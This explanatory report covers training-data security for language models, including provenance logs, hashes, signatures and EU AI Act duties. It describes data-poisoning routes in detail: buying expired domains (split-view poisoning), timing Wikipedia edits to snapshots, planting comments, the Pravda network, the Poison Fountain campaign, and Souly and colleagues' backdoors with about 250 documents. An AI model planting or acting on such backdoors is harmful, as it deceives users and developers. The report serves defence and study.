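# Securing training data for language models: poisoned text, sensitive data and gaps in coverage

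## What training data does to a model, and three ways a corpus can fail

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on text rather than writing its rules by hand. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and change them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text, called the corpus. The model gets its facts, habits, coding skill and gaps from the corpus. Anyone who can change the corpus can therefore change the model, and private text in the corpus can appear in the model's output.

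A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For example, "unlocking" might become "un", "lock" and "ing". At each position in a document, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model to make the total loss as small as possible.

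### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Few developers publish the text they use, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data used at every stage of training for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Other developers use more text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 25 trillion tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.

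A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, starting with fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers. This stage still trains the model to predict the next token. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, with the question and the earlier part of the answer as context. For Olmo 3, other language models wrote most of these answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question to shift the model towards the better ones.

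In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question instead of copying a set one. A checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The data consists of the questions and whatever determines the score, such as a reference answer or a test for a piece of code. Someone who alters a reference answer therefore changes which answers training rewards. For this reason, the software-security foundation OWASP asks developers in *Development-time threats* to restrict access to feedback data and reward functions as well as to ordinary training text.

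| Stage of Olmo 3 | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents |
| Midtraining | Selected maths, code and question-answering text | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with short ones | 50 or 100 billion tokens, by model size |
| Fine-tuning | Questions with worked answers | About 2.25 million examples |
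| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions with a way to score answers | About 100,000 questions |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of its pretraining text. SmolLM3, another open model, had 37.5 billion tokens of post-training after 11.2 trillion in the earlier stages. Post-training sets are small, but they come last and shape how the model treats requests, so a single bad item in them is more worrying than a single bad web page.

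### How text becomes behaviour

In one training step, the program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that really came next, the step pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. A token given a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01, and one given 1% gets a push of 0.99, so text that the model predicts poorly changes it much more than text it already predicts well.

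Suppose, as an invented example, that a corpus has a billion pages, 300 of them contain the sentence "The Orsley ferry runs on Tuesdays", and no other page mentions the ferry. Training on each of the 300 raises the probability that the model assigns to "Tuesdays" after "The Orsley ferry runs on". Training on the other pages barely lowers it. The loss for a given context is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and here "Tuesdays" follows the context all 300 times.

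Now suppose that another 300 pages contain "The capital of France is Lyon" and three million have the same sentence with "Paris". The 300 pages are the same number and share of the corpus as before, yet the best prediction gives "Lyon" a probability of 300 in 3,000,300, or about 0.01%. That probability depends on how often other text continues the same words differently, not on the size of the whole corpus.

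Real models keep no table of phrases, so pages about other ferries have some effect on the prediction, and later training can weaken a pattern. The timing of planted samples also seems to matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the model needed more planted samples in total when each batch contained many of them. They hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on a pattern to learn it.

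### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A US federal standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the open-source security group OpenSSF, describes availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". All three properties apply to a corpus if these definitions are read somewhat loosely.

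Confidential text in a corpus can leak from storage or from the trained model. Ordinary software developers can test with fake records, but as OWASP points out, people who train models need the real data. That data therefore sits in the development environment, where a thief or a careless employee can leak it. A model memorises training text when it stores the text closely enough to reproduce it, and extraction is getting the model to output that text. Encryption and access controls help only with leaks from storage. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that a model may reveal training data to people who query it, even if the developer kept that data secret throughout training.

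Integrity is the term whose usual meaning has to be extended the most to cover training data. A file has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission, which a checksum (a short code computed from the contents) can confirm. But when a developer collects text from the public web, anyone can contribute. An attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler to collect it, and the page's checksum will still match. So a defender also has to ask whether somebody wrote the text in order to change a model, which a checksum can't detect.

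Availability means that developers can still get the text when they need it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and OWASP notes that the content behind an address can change or vanish. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that market incentives already protect availability, because outages cost money, while integrity gets too little attention. That is fair for a running service but less convincing for an old copy of a corpus, which earns nothing until someone finds bad data and has to retrain without it.

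### Poisoned text, sensitive text and poor coverage

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data to change what a model learns. OWASP divides it by effect into sabotage and backdoors. Sabotage makes the model worse on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing has a decent chance of catching it. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a string or a circumstance. As in the Orsley ferry example, the attacker pairs a phrase that nobody else uses with the behaviour they want, so no other text weakens the association. A rare trigger also helps the attacker stay hidden, because ordinary users will not set it off by accident.

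Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. They also measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger and when it had a similar string. Those two figures matter because a model that switches to German at random doesn't have a backdoor, only a fault that somebody will notice.

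The size of an attack can be stated as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents in a corpus, or as a poison share, the fraction of the corpus that they make up. For Olmo 3, a poison count of 300 would be a share of about one in 13 million pretraining documents, one in 7,500 fine-tuning examples, or one in 330 reinforcement-learning questions. The count is the better measure of danger, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model size that Souly and colleagues pretrained. But the count can understate how often a model trains on poisoned text, because developers repeat text they value. The Olmo 3 mix holds about three times as many code tokens as the pool it came from, so a planted code file that survived the filters would appear in training about three times on average.

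Sensitive text, such as personal records, passwords or hazardous instructions, does harm if a model outputs it. It can end up in a corpus without anyone meaning harm. The same fact can be harmless in one document and sensitive in another. Ettinger and colleagues screened their PDFs by whether each type of document was meant for the public. They kept research papers that name an author's employer and aimed to remove documents like bank statements, which might contain the same name and employer.

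Coverage is how well a corpus represents the languages, people, views and situations the model will meet. Poor coverage is often a side effect of sensible choices. The Olmo 3 web filter kept only documents that contain English text, and the dedicated multilingual set made up about 4% of the fine-tuning examples. The team also gave extra weight to science, maths and code, which they say led to clear gains in those subjects and a slight loss in general knowledge.

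Sources disagree on whether failures without an attacker belong under security. NIST leaves them out of its catalogue, and OWASP puts accidental falsehoods in training data outside the scope of security. But NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US intelligence agency wrote with allied bodies, lists data drift (a growing mismatch between the training data and the data the model receives in use) among its three main risks. The narrower view has some merit, since access controls and signatures don't help when a language is missing from the corpus.

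A defender who ignores coverage will miss real attacks. NIST's list of ways around a model's safeguards includes translating a request into a less common language that the safety training may not have covered. Thin coverage should also make poisoning easier. If a subject has only ten genuine pages, 300 planted ones would make up 97% of what the model reads about it. Defences can create gaps too. Every filter that removes poisoned or private text removes some innocent text as well, and the losses may fall mostly on one group or dialect, so whoever runs the filter has to check what it removes.

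### Why reviewing a corpus is unlike reviewing code

A programmer who suspects a fault in ordinary software can read the code, find the line, see who added it and delete it. Very little of this is possible with a training corpus, which is too large for anyone to read in full. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, Olmo 3's pretraining text would take one person about 34,000 years of nonstop reading. Software scanned every page, but the web filters looked for spam, repetition and low quality. OWASP warns that standard quality checks are not enough against deliberately altered text, and NIST says that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

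The finished model is even harder to inspect. Each training step adjusts a vast number of parameters and later steps adjust them again, so no parameter corresponds to a single page. Someone who opens the model file sees billions of numbers that they can't interpret by eye. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Deleting a bad page from the corpus afterwards does not change a model already trained on it.

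That is why most of the work comes before training. The first steps are to list who can change the corpus and to record each text's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The next are to estimate what poisoned text could do, check the fine-tuning data, screen the corpus, limit memorisation, remove sensitive material and check coverage. The last steps, after training, are to test the model and repair any problems the tests find.

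## Listing who can change the corpus and recording where its text came from

A defender starts by listing, for each source of text, everyone who could have put something into it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists the groups that handle training text: the people who produce it (such as bloggers, journalists and researchers), the aggregators who gather it, the processors who clean it, the vendors who sell it and the developers who train on it. Any of them may be able to add or alter text, and the producers need no access to the developer's computers to do so.

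| Source of text | Who can write to it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Anyone with a website, and anyone who can comment on someone else's | Blocklists of known bad sites, content filters, and the address and crawl date of every page |
| Wikipedia | Anyone, until another editor reverts the change | Copies that editors have had time to correct |
| Code repositories | The owner, and anyone whose changes the owner accepts | A fixed version of each repository, with its history |
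| Contractors | The contractor's staff and freelancers, and anyone who breaks into its systems | Signed deliveries and sample checks by other people |
| User feedback | Every user, including one person with many accounts | Limits per account, and checks before training |
| Public datasets | The publisher and, for lists of web addresses, whoever owns those addresses now | Hashes that the downloader verifies |
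| Insiders | Staff who can change the stored data or the code that processes it | Narrow access, signed changes and a log that nobody can rewrite |

User feedback is easy to leave off such a list because it arrives after the model is finished. NSA and its partners advise developers to apply the same security standards to feedback as to training data, and to validate the model again whenever they add new feedback.

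### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could gain that ability. One affects datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, which some publishers prefer because of cost, privacy or copyright. The publisher looks at each address once, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the content again later. If the content changes in between, they get something the publisher never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

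The weak point is the domain name, which a website owner rents. If the owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and serve anything at the addresses in the dataset. LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million captioned images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Controlling 0.01% of the list, or about 41,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year. Recent datasets have the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in 2022, a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of it.

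To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also swapped 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model gave the targeted image the wrong label in 60% of attempts. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none, as the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advert.

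A cryptographic hash blocks this route. It is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches it. The publisher stores a hash of each item at collection. After downloading the items, the user's software computes the hashes again and discards any item whose hash has changed.

Rejecting every file whose hash has changed can throw away a lot of innocent data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, though resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to change its hash. Looser hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can make a harmful image that passes them. A strict check would probably discard an even larger share of web pages, since a new date or menu changes the hash, so it is better to keep a copy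 of the text itself.

Someone also has to check the hashes. Two of the older datasets came with them, but Carlini and colleagues found only one script that verified them among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset. Six of the larger datasets added hashes after the team contacted their maintainers.

A hash can show that a stored page has changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the page was already bad by then. A developer who crawls the web has no earlier, clean version to compare the page with.

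### Edits timed to a snapshot

The other route is through Wikipedia, which does not allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if the copying process reaches the article first, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an edit timed to exploit this.

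They found that the copying process took articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They estimated from 18 months of edit history that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining these results, they calculated that well-timed edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles would have ended up in the copy. They made no edits themselves. The 6.5% figure is too high for a mass attack, because it ignores account bans and limits on how fast anyone can edit. It may be too low for someone targeting a few particular articles, who can try again after each reversion.

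Smaller Wikipedia editions are often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages the team studied, 22 were easier to poison than English. The median across the languages was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a developer working in a language with little other text has more reason to worry about poisoning than one working in English.

Hashes don't help here, because the bad edit is part of the official copy. Copying articles in random order does help. Suppose the process takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit. An edit made at an arbitrary moment reaches the copy only if the article's turn falls within those 2.5 hours, a chance of about 10% (2.5 ÷ 24). A developer could also hold the copy back for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. This doesn't require Wikipedia's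 help, because the edit history is public. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day leaves a fifth as many as waiting five minutes. Neither method catches an edit that looks correct to the editors.

### Comments and code on other people's sites

Wikipedia is a tiny part of most corpora, and an attacker can't know which of the web's other pages a developer will keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a developer is to keep text left in a public comment section. Without posting anything online, they replaced comments in stored copies of pages with their own text and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3.

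They detected comments on 3.4% of some 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. When software stripped the pages down to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the filters. The chance for a random page is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for a backdoor. At 0.13%, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 (250 ÷ 0.0013). An attacker would skip the 96.6% of those pages that have no comments, and would then need about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), which is more worrying. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that every site accepts the comment, no moderator removes it and Common Crawl visits the page afterwards.

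Adverts also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't get into the training data, because it is missing from the plain text that crawlers save. A developer who wants to stop outsiders from adding text through comments could remove comment sections from pages, but this would also remove a lot of ordinary conversation. A less drastic step is to record which documents contain comments, so that someone can find them later.

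Code repositories are open in a similar way. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and that this later let users get around the model's safeguards. Their source is a post that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim comes from the attacker. Settling whether it is true would require a comparison with a model trained without the text. Developers can at least record the exact version of each repository they copied, so that they can spot later changes.

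### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to fill the web with text for AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Researchers often say that these articles are really meant for language models, and they call this tactic "LLM grooming".

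There is good evidence that the text has reached places where developers look for data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl's monthly releases hold roughly two billion pages each, so even if one release contained all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it. But as in the Paris and Lyon example, the effect depends on how much other text covers the same subject, and for an obscure claim about a Ukrainian village, 40,000 pages could be nearly all the text there is. An earlier DFRLab investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found that Wikipedia articles cited the network as a source.

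The evidence that this text has changed a model is much weaker. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of known articles to see whether it would continue them. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. So a model may not memorise text that is in the crawl, and may not even have trained on it. DFRLab could not run the test on the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than the model's data. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is reasonable for the RT article, but for Pravda the study shows only that the pages are in a public archive.

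Most of the alarm came from tests of finished chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), written for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found little sign of successful grooming and blamed gaps in credible information instead. The figures from their 13 questions, given below, come from UTS (2025), an Australian university. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest test, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), collected nearly 90,000 answers.

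| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked stories | 4 | 5% |
| GDI | Contested subjects that mainstream news barely covers | 2 | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news | 5 | Under 10% |

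These results are more compatible than they look, because the tests used different kinds of questions. Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier work for relying on a small number of questions, and their own rate fell further when the questions came from ordinary news. Their figure is the best guide to what a typical user sees. GDI deliberately tested weak spots, which seem to be real.

A developer can't tell from any of the four figures whether the training data is bad, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. GDI describes its models as retrieving pages from the few sites that cover a subject, and Sadeghi and Blachez also write about "retrieved data". An operator can block a site from live search today, as DFRLab points out, but blocking it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from training on the site's text. A tester can check whether an answer came from search or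 from training by switching the search tool off and asking again.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too quick for a new round of pretraining, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

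Blocking known propaganda domains is also the obvious way to protect a corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model trained without data from EU-sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network. Its developer knew of no earlier model whose data had been filtered for propaganda in this way. Developers can also check data they already have. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi describes searching old Common Crawl releases for 306 domains linked to such networks. A blocklist does not stop text from a site that nobody has identified yet, or from a respectable site that repeats the same propaganda.

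### Activists and website owners

Some people want to damage models in general rather than spread a particular story. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a repost of a report in The Register, describes Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website operators to add links leading AI crawlers to poisoned data. The Register's source, who works for a large US technology company and asked to stay anonymous, said the idea came from the finding that a few malicious documents are enough to do harm. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that the campaigners think regulation can't work and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement that is both a protest and a security concern.

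These reports are good evidence that the campaigners are serious and have a way to distribute bad text, but not that any released model got worse. Advertising the links also makes them easier for developers to find and block. The more serious concern for developers is that, if the campaigners really do work at AI companies, some of them may have better ways to alter a corpus than putting links on a website.

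Website owners can put junk into a corpus without wanting to harm a model. The internet company Cloudflare offers a tool that leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages to waste the crawlers' resources (Schneier, 2025, *AI Data Poisoning*). The simplest protection is to respect websites' rules on crawling, because the maze targets crawlers that break them.

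### When someone steals the data

The controls so far concern people who can write to the corpus, but people who can only read it can also do harm. The 2026 break-in at Mercor shows how they can get in through a supplier. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers download millions of times a day. Mercor told her it was one of thousands of companies affected.

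Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the experts it works with, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. The criminal group Lapsus$ published samples and claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Nolan treats reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets as unconfirmed, and Mercor's letter does not mention them. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies were also worried about their data selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies. OpenAI began an investigation but did not pause its projects with Mercor.

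Stolen instructions of that kind could help an attacker poison data later, because someone who knows what reviewers look for can write bad examples that pass. An intruder who can read files can sometimes change them too. Nobody has reported that this happened at Mercor, but a careful customer would want to rule it out, for example by comparing the files now in use with hashes from before 24 March. Files that arrived during or after the break-in have no earlier hashes to compare against, so people need to check them afresh.

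A developer can do a lot to prevent theft by encrypting the data, limiting who can read it, and making suppliers delete their copies after delivery. These measures do little about bad text that arrives through a legitimate channel, which is why *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) singles out poisoning as a problem that encryption and access controls do not solve. Sherman advises companies to "know your supplier" and check the security of everyone who provides data. The Mercor case suggests that companies should also ask which outside software the supplier depends on.

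### Hashes, signatures and a provenance log

The most detailed official procedure is the May 2025 guidance from NSA, two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Put in order of work, its main steps are:

1. Use authoritative sources where possible, and ask suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no data known to be compromised.
2. Check each dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and keep anything suspicious out of storage.
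3. Sign the dataset on arrival, and use hashes to check it whenever it moves.
4. Sort data by sensitivity, restrict who can read or change it, and encrypt it.
5. Record every lasting change as a new entry in a log, with the signature of the person who made it.
6. Verify the log before each training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

Signatures are necessary because a hash doesn't show who computed it. An insider who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it. To sign a file, a person uses a secret key to turn its hash into a second code, the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. The insider would need a colleague's secret key to make a change look like the colleague's work.

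The log should be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not edit or remove old ones, so that no single person can change the data without leaving a trace. This can conflict with privacy law and with the need to remove bad text, and NSA and its partners accept that developers will sometimes have to delete old material. Storing hashes and descriptions in the log instead of the text avoids most of the conflict, because developers can then delete the text and keep the entry about it.

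The second step is by far the hardest for a web crawl. The guidance calls filtering at that scale a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. It also suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. That would hinder someone with a single site, but a network with 190 sites can easily make its stories look widely reported. The rule would also remove true facts that only one local website has published.

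### A worked record

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer obtains the archive of a hill-farming forum directly from its owner. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Public posts from 2009 to 2026 |
| People able to write to it | 14,000 members and six moderators |
| Permission | Licence from the forum's owner, 20 May 2026 |
| Arrival | 3 June: 412,000 posts, hash 9f2c…a41d, signatures of the owner and of engineer A |
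| First change | 5 June: 9,300 duplicates out, hash 27be…50c9, signature of engineer A |
| Second change | 9 June: 2,100 posts with private contact details out, hash c083…7e12, signature of engineer B |
| Final content | 400,600 posts, each with its number, account and date |
| Access | 11 people can read it and two can change it |
| Use | Pretraining run of 1 July, one pass |

In September the owner writes that a stranger controlled a moderator's account from 11 to 22 May and wrote 340 posts. Every hash and signature in the record is still valid, because the posts were already there when the owner made the file. But each post has an account and date attached, so the engineers search for that account and those dates. They find 331 of the 340 posts in the final version; the other nine were removed as duplicates. The 331 make up one in every 1,210 posts in that version, and there are more of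 them than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The last line of the record shows which model trained on these posts.

If the developer had kept only the text and one hash for the whole file, the engineers would have had to guess which posts were the stranger's or throw out all 400,600. They might not have known which models to examine either. Recording the extra fields takes very little work at collection, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

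### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a small part of this information. Under Article 53, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using an official template. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For scraped text, larger companies use the template to name the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The list is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on its articles, but much less useful for finding planted text, since a small site set up for an attack would probably fall outside the top 10%.

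The Act's duties on data quality and poisoning apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also covers how the developer collected the data and where it came from. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, so these articles may affect its developer only indirectly, when a customer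 building a high-risk system asks for proof of where the training data came from.

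## Estimating how many poisoned documents change a model

After listing who can write to the corpus, a defender needs to estimate how much text those people would have to add to change the model. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, and found that this was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. If attackers needed 0.1%, size alone would protect a large corpus. They would have to add about 5.9 billion tokens to Olmo 3's corpus, two and a half times as much text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied.

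The other possibility is that an attacker needs the same number of documents, however large the corpus is. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which was true because they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison. *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, but this finding doesn't show what happens when the corpus grows.

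### The gibberish backdoor

Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on 12 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

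The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it reads certain pages, but the team chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can't be detected at that stage, because a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

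Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. At 1% the perplexity is 100, as if the model were picking from 100 equally likely tokens each time. They had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

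With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The amount of poison in the successful attack was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the largest corpus

The same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus. Changing the largest model took no more than 250 documents, but would have taken about 5,400 (0.0035% of its corpus) if success depended on the share of poisoned text.

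The attack's failure with 100 poisoned documents does not make 100 a safe number, because those runs seem to have used up their poisoned documents just before the backdoor formed. Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of perplexity during training. In the 7 and 13 billion parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250, and with 250 it ended training with the weakest backdoor of the four models.

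Larger models learn more from each example, so in comparisons across model sizes, the extra parameters may have made up for the extra clean text diluting the poison. The runs on half and double the usual text help address this because they change the corpus and keep the model the same. Over that fourfold range, perplexity started to rise after about the same number of poisoned documents. That range is modest, but the evidence from other backdoors covers a wider one.

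### Switching languages, and fading under clean training

To avoid pretraining more models from scratch, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through. They added text to plant the English-to-German backdoor described earlier, varying the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Across this range, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on so far.

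They also poisoned copies from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and just before the end. When the team kept the size of the training steps the same, every copy learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poisoned text. The clean text a model had already been trained on did not protect it, as we would expect from the ferry example in the first section.

Those four batches contained about 4,000 passages, far more than 250. Part of the difference comes from packing so much poison into each batch, which Souly and colleagues found inefficient. But the difference also means that 250 is a result for one backdoor under one set of conditions. Across these experiments, adding clean text didn't raise the number of poisoned documents needed.

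Clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by a similar amount. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing in the poison. All three backdoors had reached a success rate of nearly 100%, but they then faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two later. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues don't offer a rule for how long a backdoor lasts.

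As the effect of the poisoning fades, it also becomes harder to detect. Just after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too, which a tester might have noticed. A little clean training mostly stopped this, while the real trigger kept working. Ordinary tests of ability would not have helped either, because one poisoned Pythia model scored within a percentage point of the clean one on all eight benchmarks the team tried.

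A small amount of targeted training worked much better. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. This result overstates how well the defence would work in practice, because the training corrected the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't choose examples so well.

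### Counts in fine-tuning

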